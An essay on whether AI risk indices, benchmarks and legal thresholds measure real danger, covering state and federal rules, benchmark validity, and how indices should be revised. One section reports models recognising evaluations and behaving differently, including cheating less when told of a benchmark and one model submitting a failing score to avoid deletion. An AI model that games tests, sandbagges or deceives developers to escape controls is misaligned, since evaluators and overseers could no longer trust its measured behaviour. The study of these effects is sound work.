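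Its two models are the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. The Energy Department sorts facilities largely by how much of each radioactive material they hold, because physicists can calculate what a release of that amount would do. The four biosafety levels depend on experts' judgement of how a microbe spreads, how ill it makes people and whether a treatment exists. The manual describing them is guidance, and its publishers have revised it five times since 1984.

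Compute is the nearest AI equivalent to a quantity of plutonium, but its link to harm is much looser. Biosafety is a better comparison, though a microbe stays much the same from one laboratory to the next, whereas a model becomes more dangerous when someone gives it new tools or removes its safeguards. A hazard level for AI would have to apply to a model together with its tools and safeguards, and examiners would have to reconsider it when either changed.

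Six months is a short time for this. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected to another federal proposal because its main requirements relied on evaluation methods and loss-of-control metrics that did not yet exist, and it expected developing them to take several years. Agencies with a six-month deadline would probably have to use whatever tests are available. That might be acceptable for a first version if the law required a second one soon, but the six-month proposal sets no date for a revision.

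On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to build a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). The agencies also had to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order contains no compute threshold.

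Participating developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its first release to "trusted partners". Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) notes that the executive order expressly bars its use to require licences or approval before release.

This measure is closer to the construct than compute is, because it tests one dangerous ability directly. But outsiders can't check it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. It suggests that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers' money, should assess the standard. The White House finished the testing framework in August but still had not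 released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Secrecy makes the test harder to game, as it does for AILuminate, but it lets the agencies move the threshold without outsiders noticing.

Britain has no such scale. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British policy. The first is that Britain hasn't defined which harms are acceptable or at what point a risk becomes too great. The committee wants ministers, answerable to Parliament, to make these decisions instead of companies, and wants regulation flexible enough to keep up with the technology. Britain has no existing law on advanced AI to preserve, so if it studied California's definition of catastrophe and adopted a different one, that would suggest the American number has lasted because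 changing it is hard. Adopting the same definition would be less informative, because Britain might only want to match California's.

China has taken a looser approach. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, has an appendix on grading AI risks. The committee published the first version in 2024 and has issued a new one every year since. It can revise the guidance this often because no statute has to change with it, but frequent revision also makes it harder for companies to know what they will have to do next year.

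### Mechanisms already at work

Of the five mechanisms that have kept economic measures in place, *legal dependence* is already the strongest for AI risk thresholds. Three states have put the same threshold in statutes, and companies are starting to build procedures around them. The METR (2025) template for company safety frameworks, for example, draws mainly on the EU code and secondarily on SB 53. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, warns that it doesn't consider the template state of the art. Documents like this are easy to rewrite, so switching is still easy, but it will get harder once auditors, insurers and courts use the same definitions.

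*Coordination* has also begun, and it makes it harder for a single state to loosen the rule than to tighten it. If California alone raised its threshold to 10²⁷, developers would gain little, because New York and Illinois would still hold them to 10²⁶. If California alone lowered its threshold to 10²⁵, every developer with users there would have to comply.

The role of *interests* is less clear. Anthropic and OpenAI have both used the 50-person figure in their own documents, and a company that has organised its testing around one definition has reason to prefer it. Smaller developers benefit from the revenue threshold. But the large companies also say they want rules that can change. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* calls for institutions that update their standards and warns against "locking today's industry structure into law". Anthropic says the policy framework behind its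 draft would leave states with full authority unless Congress passes a strong federal law.

*Theory* gives some support to using compute as a measure, because research on how performance grows with scale made it look like a natural measure of capability. *Professional norms* hardly matter yet, as AI evaluators have no long series to protect. The main pressure for continuity comes from implementation. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect California's first decisions, including which companies the rules should cover, to shape how the state manages AI risk for years. They also note that acting too early can entrench a poor policy, while acting too late leaves people exposed.

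In September 2026, senators were negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws, create a duty of care for developers and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The state laws' thresholds could still survive in federal law. A bill that lets officials block models has to define when a model is too dangerous, and lawmakers could take the 50-person, $1 billion test from Anthropic's draft.

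## Tests of whether AI risk indices measure risk

It is unclear how closely AI grades and thresholds follow actual danger. Researchers have reviewed the design of benchmarks, compared safety scores with models' general ability, and studied whether models behave differently during tests. Anyone can also check the AI Safety Index by recalculating it from its published grades.

### Two reviews of benchmark design

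AI researchers mostly report a benchmark result as if it were the ability it stands for, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well benchmark designers justify inferring an ability from a benchmark result. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search and a first screening by a language model left 522. Twenty-nine experts read these and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. For each, an expert recorded what the benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the designers' claims.

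*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* covers 210 safety benchmarks and records which risks each one tests, how it expresses the size of a risk, and how it links scores to the real world.

| Review | Finding | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 445 language-model benchmarks | Don't define what they measure | 22% |
| | Use complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| | Reuse earlier benchmarks or human exams | 38% |
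| | Use statistical tests or margins of error to compare results | 16% |
| | Give evidence of construct validity | 53% |
| 210 safety benchmarks | Test only known risks, in preset ways | 81% |
| | Rely mainly on pass or fail | 79% |
| | Test single exchanges, not conversations | 68% |
| | State which risks they leave out | 34% |
| | Distinguish degrees of severity | 17% |

Reusing an exam to test AI models is a reasonable shortcut, but it can weaken the test. Some mathematics exams ban calculators, so their questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's score on such questions doesn't predict how it will do with larger numbers.

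The percentages are approximate. A second expert coded 46 of the 445 papers, and the two coders agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On a yes-or-no question, that is the same answer about 76% of the time. The 53% is also on the high side, because it includes papers that merely suggested their design was closer to what users want. Most of these benchmarks test abilities such as reasoning, and only 8% concern alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as people intend. The problem may be worse for alignment benchmarks, since experts often disagree about what words like "harmlessness" mean.

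The safety review has similar limits, and it presents its counts as trends rather than exact measurements. Testing for a known risk is not a fault in itself, but only 2 of the 210 benchmarks tested for behaviour that nobody had foreseen, so a model could do well on nearly all of them and still fail in a new way.

A refusal rate also leaves out how often people make each kind of request. The safety review suggests multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by the share of real queries that are of that kind. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. In a large collection of real conversations, the two made up about 0.05% and 5.9% of queries:

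Self-harm: (1 − 0.978) × 0.0005 = 0.000011

Sexual content: (1 − 0.848) × 0.0593 = 0.0090

The refusal rates for sexual content and self-harm look fairly close, but the estimated exposure is about 800 times higher for sexual content. The paper prints 0.0012 for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its formula, though even that figure is about a hundred times the one for self-harm. Neither estimate includes severity, and one bad reply about self-harm may do much more damage than one about sexual content.

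The number of users matters too. The researchers tested how models respond to American teenagers in distress. In scenarios involving suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell short in 12.5% of cases, but the estimated potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times as large, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. These estimates depend on rough assumptions about usage, but they show that a model's grade can be right for a parent choosing a chatbot and still mislead a health department.

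### Safety scores that follow capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond a model's general capability. They extracted the single factor that explained the most variation (71%) in 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of general ability. They then ranked the models by this factor and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. A higher score on any of the safety benchmarks means safer behaviour.

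| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |

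For comparison, scores on the math sections of the two main American college entrance exams have a correlation of about 0.82, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA were as close to a general ability test as those two sections are to each other. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present gains in general ability as progress on safety.

The choice of formula can change how closely a measure of calibration tracks accuracy. A model is well *calibrated* if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Models' scores on one common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with their accuracy. The correlation was only 0.20 for another measure, which compares stated confidence with actual accuracy more directly.

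If a test's scores correlate highly with capability, a rising score is poor evidence that a developer has worked harder on safety. The test isn't necessarily wrong, since more capable models may really repeat fewer misconceptions. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good. Negative correlations are more worrying, because they suggest that some behaviour got worse as models improved. An average of ETHICS and Sycophancy could stay flat while both changed a lot.

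The models in that study are now old, and later evidence is more mixed. Gringras (2026) found that results on one safety benchmark hardly carry over to another, whereas the benchmarks would tend to agree if they all mainly tracked capability. The newer benchmarks may test behaviour more than knowledge, which would explain the difference. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, finds that scores for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty have kept rising, but that consistency and predictability have improved more slowly than capability, and that the worst incidents seem to be getting more severe. Average scores can improve while accidents get worse, because more capable agents are given more important work.

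### Models that suspect a test

Reactivity usually comes from the people held accountable for a number, as when Britain subsidised the goods in its price index. Similarly, a developer can train a model on questions like those in a benchmark. The model itself may also react if it can recognise that it is being tested, an ability called *evaluation awareness*.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.3 for *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025). The classifiers could distinguish test prompts from real ones, and they classified existing safety tests as artificial. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS, describes British government tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions. Reading a model's answers would therefore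 miss most cases in which it recognized a test. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that a pre-release Claude model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The 80% and 96% figures don't form a trend, because considering that possibility is weaker than identifying a test.

The effect on a score depends on whether suspicion changes what the model does. Take an invented model that breaks rules in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. Suppose it suspects a test in 96% of test scenarios but only 5% of ordinary tasks:

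Measured in tests: 0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10% = 1.4%

In ordinary use: 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 10% = 9.6%

The test would understate the model's failure rate when it is unsuspecting by a factor of about seven. The model would be unsuspecting in only 40 of 1,000 scenarios and would fail about four of those, which is too few for a good estimate. Its suspicion would not bias the score if it behaved the same way whether or not it was suspicious.

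Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher writing as peralice added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them the task was part of a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour". Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, so it shows that a large effect is possible but not how common it is.

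*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study for OpenAI, found the opposite bias. All six models studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose and telling it a wrong one moved its results substantially in opposite directions. Some models may therefore fail because they misread what a test is for. The effect of knowing a test's purpose could also explain the Fable result, since peralice's line revealed both that there was a benchmark and what it measured.

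Developers don't always publish enough to estimate the bias. In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, an automated judge linked internal signs of test awareness to a choice the model made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices became safer or by how much, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

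Models' awareness that they are being tested can also distort comparisons between companies. In June 2026, Chow reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. Until then, the same test may have measured guarded behaviour in American models and ordinary behaviour in Chinese ones.

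Evaluation awareness mostly weakens reassuring results. A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, even if it recognized the test. Failure to break in is weaker evidence that it can't, because a model may hide an ability. IAPS describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. Evaluation awareness doesn't affect indicators of company conduct, such as the quality of a whistleblowing policy.

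### Recalculating the AI Safety Index

The table below converts the Future of Life Institute's domain letter grades for Summer 2026 back into numbers and combines them in three ways, starting with the institute's equally weighted average.

| Company | Published score | Equal average of letters | Existential safety counted double | Weakest domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.37 | 1.3 (D+) |
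| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 1.99 | 1.3 (D+) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.81 | 1.0 (D) |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 0.90 | 0 (F) |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0 (F) |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0 (F) |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0 (F) |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0 (F) |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0 (F) |

All nine equally weighted averages are lower than the published scores, as would be expected if the institute rounds domain grades down, which it seems to do with overall grades. A domain score of 2.6 would then appear as a C+ and convert back to only 2.3, and any score below 0.7 would appear as an F and convert to 0.

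With equal weights, and with existential safety counted double, the order stays the same except that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud swap places. Rounding alone could cause that swap. A second calculation avoids most of the rounding by starting from the published score:

(6 × published score + existential safety) ÷ 7

Anthropic's existential safety score must be between 1.3 and 1.7, so its new total is between 2.47 and 2.52. The same calculation for the other companies leaves only Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud too close to rank against each other.

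Scoring each company by its weakest domain changes the ranking. Anthropic and OpenAI tie for first, Google DeepMind comes third, and the other six companies tie for last. This rule makes sense if one serious gap is enough to cause a disaster, but it bases each company's score on a single grade and discards the rest.

With these letter grades, no set of weights can reverse the order of the top four companies. Anthropic's grade is at least as good as OpenAI's in every domain, OpenAI's is at least as good as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's is always better than Meta's. The unrounded scores put OpenAI slightly ahead of Anthropic on risk assessment, so an index based almost entirely on that domain would put OpenAI first. Alibaba Cloud has a C− for current harms and Meta has a D−, so Alibaba Cloud would take fourth place from Meta if that domain counted for more than about three times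 as much as each of the others.

The ranking at the top is therefore robust to the choice of weights, but this doesn't show that it measures safety. One panel graded all six domains, mostly from what companies chose to publish, so a company that disclosed a lot could score well in every domain. The three leaders also make some of the most capable models. As with the benchmarks in *Safetywashing*, the grades might partly reflect the resources and skill that make a company good at building AI.

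### Credit for a survey and a signature

If a reviewer weights the information sharing indicators evenly, the ones for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing the call to prohibit superintelligence can each add at most

4.3 ÷ 60 = 0.07

to an overall score. That is too little to affect the top four but enough to matter for fifth place, where Z.ai leads Alibaba Cloud by 0.01. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, while Alibaba Cloud did neither. Both got a D for information sharing, so any advantage was small, but it could still account for the gap.

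There is a good case for using the survey, because without it the institute would have known much less about Google DeepMind's whistleblowing policy. The company has not made the policy public, but the details it gave in the survey earned the policy 5.6 out of 10 for quality. Anthropic and OpenAI, which publish theirs, got 5.7 and 5.4. Answering the survey is also a form of openness, which the domain is meant to measure. But a company that answers can be credited twice, for the evidence it provides and for taking part.

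The case for the signature is weaker. The institute argues that an endorsement, especially from its leadership, publicly commits a company to restraint. A company that gives up a possible product does show some commitment, but signing requires little of it. Z.ai's chief executive was the only leader of a graded company to sign, yet Z.ai has no published safety framework and got an F for existential safety.

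### Incidents as an outcome measure

Actual harm seems a more direct measure of risk than grades or test scores. Trout and colleagues divide an index of AI incidents by an index of usage, since more use creates more opportunities for something to go wrong. They recalculate the result with one or two components left out, and discuss biases in both indices and whether the ratio measures what it should. Contributors to their report include insurers, academics and employees of AI companies. The corresponding author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the insurance market that Trout and colleagues hope to create.

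A ratio of incidents to usage can hide what changed. Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?*, show this with Chatbot Arena, where people compare pairs of models. Between June and August 2024, the share of comparisons involving Claude models fell from 34.6% to 16.4%, as fourteen new models joined and took up 57% of the later comparisons. The fall could look like a loss of popularity, but Claude models' win rate hardly changed after allowing for changes in their opponents and in the mix of Claude models.

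If 100 incidents occur in a billion uses one year and 150 in two billion uses the next, the rate falls from 100 to 75 per billion while the total rises by half. A customer might care more about the rate and a hospital about the total. Readers can see both changes only if the publisher releases the numbers of incidents and uses as well as the rate.

Even both counts would not settle the question, because many incidents never become public. If journalists and courts found 20% of them one year and 40% the next, the recorded number would double even if the harm had not changed. A company that reports its own failures would look worse than one that hides them. A simple count also leaves out severity, so an invented refund policy, one of the early incidents Trout and colleagues mention, would count the same as a wrongful death.

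New laws may produce better data. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, and New York's law sets a limit of 72 hours. The definition covers:

- theft of or tampering with a model that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control that leads to death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, in a way that raises catastrophic risk

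The last of these counts even if no one is hurt, as long as it happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Reports of such cases could become the first comparable record of near misses. Trout and colleagues also want a voluntary, anonymous reporting system like the one NASA runs for aviation. Their system might collect less serious cases that the law doesn't cover.

### What would validate an index

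The first kind of evidence that an index measures risk is agreement with independent measures. The AI Safety Index and SaferAI's ratings share evidence, so agreement between them counts for little. Within the AI Safety Index, companies' ranks on current harms, the domain closest to outcomes, have a correlation of about 0.73 with their ranks on the average of the other five domains. This is weak support because the same panel graded all six. A better comparison would use results that the panel had not seen, such as government tests of unreleased models or insurance claims.

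The second kind is prediction, which is difficult for the most serious risks. Suppose nine companies have each gone three years without causing a catastrophe. If each really had a 10% chance of causing one every year, the chance of such a clean record would be

0.9²⁷ = 6%

Three years without a catastrophe can't rule out a risk that almost everyone would consider unacceptable, let alone show which company is safest. Near misses and smaller incidents are more common, but an index that predicts them might still fail to predict a catastrophe with different causes.

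A fair test would fix companies' grades in advance, then check whether those with better grades had fewer incidents relative to use. With only nine companies, the rank correlation would have to be about 0.7 to be unlikely to arise by chance. Grading individual models would provide more cases. The index should also predict incidents better than simple alternatives, such as a company's number of incidents the year before; otherwise, its 37 indicators add little predictive value.

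Reactivity also complicates this trial. A company that gets an F may improve its practices and then have few incidents, which would make the original grade look wrong even though it had done some good. Researchers could partly allow for this by recording what each company changed after the grades came out.

Insurers may run such a trial for their own reasons. Trout and colleagues recommend using test results to help set premiums, and an insurer that relied on misleading results would lose money. The main obstacle is that AI agents change faster than claims accumulate. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would grow 64-fold while an insurer collected two years of claims, and the evidence would describe agents that few customers still used.

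## Building an AI risk index that can be corrected

Nobody can yet show which AI risk index comes closest to measuring actual danger, so index makers should expect to find mistakes in their work. In economic statistics, how long a mistake took to correct often depended less on the data than on how people had worded, published and used the measure. AI index makers and legislators face similar choices now, while most of the indices are still easy to change.

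### State the construct separately from the formula

During the Second World War, American unions and the Bureau of Labor Statistics argued over whether the price index was accurate, but they mostly disagreed about what it should measure. A written statement of the construct, meaning what the index is supposed to measure, helps keep these two arguments separate. The statement should still make sense if the makers of the index replaced every test in it. For an AI model, it might read "the number of deaths and serious injuries that use of this model is likely to cause in the next year, given its safeguards at release". The tests and weights would go in a separate document. A critic could then object to the tests, which the makers can replace, or to the construct, which would call for a different index under a different name.

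Builders of country rankings have already worked out much of the method. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), gives technical guidelines for indices that compare countries on matters such as innovation. The JRC's *Step 1 & 2* (2018), a set of training slides, tells designers to have a clear definition of the concept. The European Commission's *10 Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators and Scoreboards* adds some statistical checks:

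- An indicator with a correlation above 0.95 dominates the index.
- An indicator with a correlation between −0.3 and 0.3 has too little influence.
- An indicator with a correlation below −0.3 works against the rest.
- A correlation above 0.6 between the whole index and something like population suggests a bias.

For AI safety, the nearest equivalent of population is general capability. Three of the benchmarks examined in *Safetywashing* had correlations of about 0.8 with capability, so an index built mainly from them would probably fail the last check. The cut-offs work better for rankings of many countries than for rankings of nine companies, where a correlation of 0.6 can easily arise by chance.

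An index can lose some support when its makers define clearly what it measures. The 1944 Washington meeting on national income reached agreement partly by giving up the search for a measure of welfare. People who all favour "AI safety" may likewise disagree about whether it includes copyright or flattery. MLCommons accepts some loss of support by listing the 12 hazards that its AILuminate benchmark covers.

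### Publish several measures, with ranges

The US unemployment survey produces six rates, U-1 to U-6, from the same interviews, so users can see how much the rate depends on the definition. Epoch AI does something similar for AI capability. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's overall index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Fable led by 167 to 164.

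A risk index could publish separate scores for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control in the same way. A law about hacking could then refer to the hacking score, so a change to the biology tests would not affect the law.

Each score also needs a range. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* finds that safety benchmarks typically report scores without confidence intervals. It recommends calling a result an "observed frequency" rather than a "probability", which suggests that the result also holds outside the test. Epoch AI does publish ranges, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives Gemini 3 Pro's score on a set of very hard mathematics problems as 19%, plus or minus 6 points.

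Ranges make an index harder to use in law. If a model scores 66, plus or minus 4, and a duty begins at 65, its developer will argue that the true score is 63. Legislators can settle this in advance by specifying which end of the range counts. For a risk of mass deaths, it would make sense to use the higher-risk end and accept some unnecessary audits.

The range should cover the designers' choices as well as random error. The European Commission guide recommends listing the main uncertain choices, testing how each affects scores or ranks, and explaining why some countries' results change a lot. For the AI Safety Index, that would mean publishing results under several sets of weights.

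### A stable ranking can hide an unstable index

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026, revised November 2026) gives a good reason to check scores as well as ranks. It estimates how fast the price of AI services at a given level of capability fell between January 2025 and July 2026. Posted prices of existing models fell by only about 7% a year, but new models offered more capability for a similar price.

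To measure capability, Zhu combined results from 64 benchmarks into one scale. Ten of them, called anchors, had scores for both older and newer models and so linked the two. Six anchors worked differently for models released in different years, which could happen if developers had trained newer models on the questions. Zhu removed the six and recalculated everything. The ranking of 496 models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new orders, but the estimated price decline slowed:

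| How Zhu handled errors in the capability scores | Yearly fall, all ten anchors | Yearly fall, without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Drew many plausible scores for each model (the method chosen in advance) | 40% | 29% |
| Moved uncertain scores towards those of similar models | 53% | 30% |
| Treated the scores as exact | 59% | 32% |

The slowdown is clear in the last two rows. In the first row it could be due to chance, so the study does not establish a slowdown under the method Zhu had committed to. The result also does not prove that the six benchmarks were contaminated, since models from different years differ in other ways.

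A price index depends on the distances between models as well as their order. Suppose three models score 10, 20 and 30 on one scale and 10, 12 and 30 on another. The order is the same, but the second model's lead over the first is five times as large on the first scale. A legal trigger at 15 would cover the second model only on the first scale. Recalculating the AI Safety Index with different weights mostly kept the companies in the same order, which is reassuring for someone choosing between them but much less so for legislators attaching duties to a particular grade.

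### Number the versions and run them side by side

Epoch AI's revision of its math benchmark, FrontierMath, is a useful example for a risk index, although FrontierMath measures ability rather than danger. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned users that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, before any corrected scores were ready. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* announced a new version, with 135 of the 350 problems corrected and 12 removed. The old version is still online, with a numbered list of changes. When Epoch AI corrected a single problem in January 2026, it retested every model that had scored over 10% on the hardest tier.

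A tester can give a new test to last year's model if the developer still offers it, but economic statisticians can't go back and ask the households of 1944 a better question. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) argues that being able to retest old models makes benchmarks cheaper and faster to retire than training data. For company grades, the equivalent is to have the new panel grade some of the old evidence.

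An overlap costs money, since someone has to produce everything twice, and it can mislead if the two versions cover different groups, as happened with the US bureau's parallel unemployment survey in the early 1990s. The overlap also needs an end date, which the American wage earners' price index never had.

Sometimes an overlap shows that two versions cannot be joined at all. Suppose an index scores three models, with higher scores meaning more danger, and its makers run both versions for six months:

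| Model | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 1 ÷ version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 1.33 |
| B | 70 | 35 | 2.00 |
| C | 60 | 45 | 1.33 |
| Average | 70 | 46.7 | 1.50 |

The usual way to join two series is to multiply the new figures by a single linking factor. If the factor is 1.5, the ratio of the averages, the version 2 scores become 90 for A, 52.5 for B and 67.5 for C. The average returns to 70, but B is now below C. No other positive factor would fix this, because multiplying B's 35 and C's 45 by the same positive number keeps B lower. Adding a fixed amount to every score also keeps B lower.

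Now suppose a law requires an outside audit of any model that scores 65 or more.

| Scores used | A | B | C | Models audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 80 | 70 | 60 | A and B |
| Version 2, unadjusted | 60 | 35 | 45 | None |
| Version 2 × 1.33 | 80 | 46.7 | 60 | A |
| Version 2 × 1.5 | 90 | 52.5 | 67.5 | A and C |
| Version 2 × 2 | 120 | 70 | 90 | A, B and C |

If the law sets the threshold at "65 on the index", no company needs an audit under the new version, although none of the models has changed. If the law allows a linking factor, whoever picks the factor decides which companies need an audit. No factor gives the original result, because it would have to be at least 1.86 to include B and below 1.44 to exclude C.

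The regulator therefore has to set a new trigger for version 2 and give reasons. It also needs to find out why B's score fell so much more than the others'. If version 1 exaggerated B's danger, B should no longer need an audit. But B may instead recognise the new tests and behave better in them, in which case it should still be audited. Until the regulator knows, it could audit any model that crosses the trigger on either version. With a new trigger of 40, this would mean auditing all three for a while, which is reasonable if audits cost little compared with the harm they might prevent.

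### Set review dates and conditions for retirement

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark *saturated* when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the highest level that seems achievable. If the scores are bunched well below that level, the benchmark has only stagnated, and scores may spread out again as models improve.

To measure how closely the scores are bunched, they compare the best and fifth-best models:

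*R* = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

saturation index = e^(−*R*²)

The index runs from 0 to 1, and a high value means that random error could easily explain the gap. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the error using the square root of the number of questions, to stop huge tests from dominating. Suppose the best model gets 95% on a test of 400 questions and the fifth-best gets 92%. If the calculation uses √400 = 20, the standard error is 7.8 points, *R* is 0.39 and the index is 0.86, which they class as high. If it uses all 400, the standard error is 1.7 points and the index is 0.05, which they class as low.

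Akhtar and colleagues found that 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks were saturated, with higher rates among older ones. Keeping the questions private did not seem to help much, but only four of the benchmarks did this. When they used the full count in their formula instead of its square root, the benchmarks stayed in a similar order (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same band out of five. A rule for retiring a test therefore has to fix the exact formula in advance, or people will argue over which one to use when a favourite test is due to be retired.

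FrontierMath's hardest tier shows how quickly a test can become too easy. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, and Epoch AI wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, according to the Chinese technology site 量子位 (*AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, 2026). Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the problems before the second score, but this explains little of the rise. Even if all 19 had been impossible to answer correctly, the first score would have been about 8% on the rest.

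According to Coyle, people involved in revising the international rules for national accounts say a revision typically takes 15 to 20 years. FrontierMath's hardest tier went from nearly impossible for AI to nearly solved in 14 months. At that rate, AI could nearly solve about 13 to 17 such tests, one after another, during a single revision. Mathematics may be an extreme case, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test.

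If reviews are two years apart, a test's whole useful life could fall between them. Reviewing every six months, or sooner if the saturation index passes a set level, would be safer. A test should also get an early review if it still separates models but no longer tracks what it is meant to measure. The British Treasury had a similar problem in the early 1980s, when it set limits on the growth of particular measures of the money supply. The link between those measures and spending then changed, and the measures grew far faster than planned. To detect such a change, a risk index would need to be checked against incidents.

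The right response to a saturated test, one on which every leading model gets full marks, depends on what the test measures. If it measures whether models can break into a network, full marks show that they all have a dangerous capability. The index should keep a permanent record of that result and use a harder test to rank the models. If the test measures whether models refuse dangerous requests, they may all be safe or may all detect that they are being tested, so evaluators should keep checking them.

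The replacement test should be ready early. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 mathematical problems that nobody had solved by August 2026. Astra solved 3% and the other four solved none. The test therefore has plenty of room to measure improvement, but it can't yet rank those four systems.

San Joaquin and colleagues want designers to write a retirement plan when they create a benchmark. The decision to retire a benchmark would follow a regular assessment, a published report explaining how to read past results, and a notice to users. Its developers could appeal to independent experts. San Joaquin and colleagues also suggest that the European Union's AI Office keep a list of retired safety tests. Companies have little reason to retire a test they do well on, so an outside body probably needs the power to start the process.

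### Name a purpose and a responsible body in law

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics could correct the large housing error in its price index because tax law and wage contracts named the index but left the method to the bureau. AI laws could likewise name the risk and leave the method of measuring it to an agency. A hypothetical law might cover "any model that could give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, as determined by the agency's current published method", instead of "any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations". It would require the agency to review the method every six months and explain each change.

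The EU's AI Act comes closer to this than the American state laws because the European Commission can both change the computing threshold and add benchmarks for deciding which models pose a systemic risk.

This flexibility makes it harder for developers to plan, because training a model takes months and the rules may change before it is finished. An agency can help by announcing changes in advance, as Britain did with the 2030 correction to the RPI, though ten years' notice would be too long for AI. The agency also needs an emergency procedure in case a model has a dangerous ability that the current method misses.

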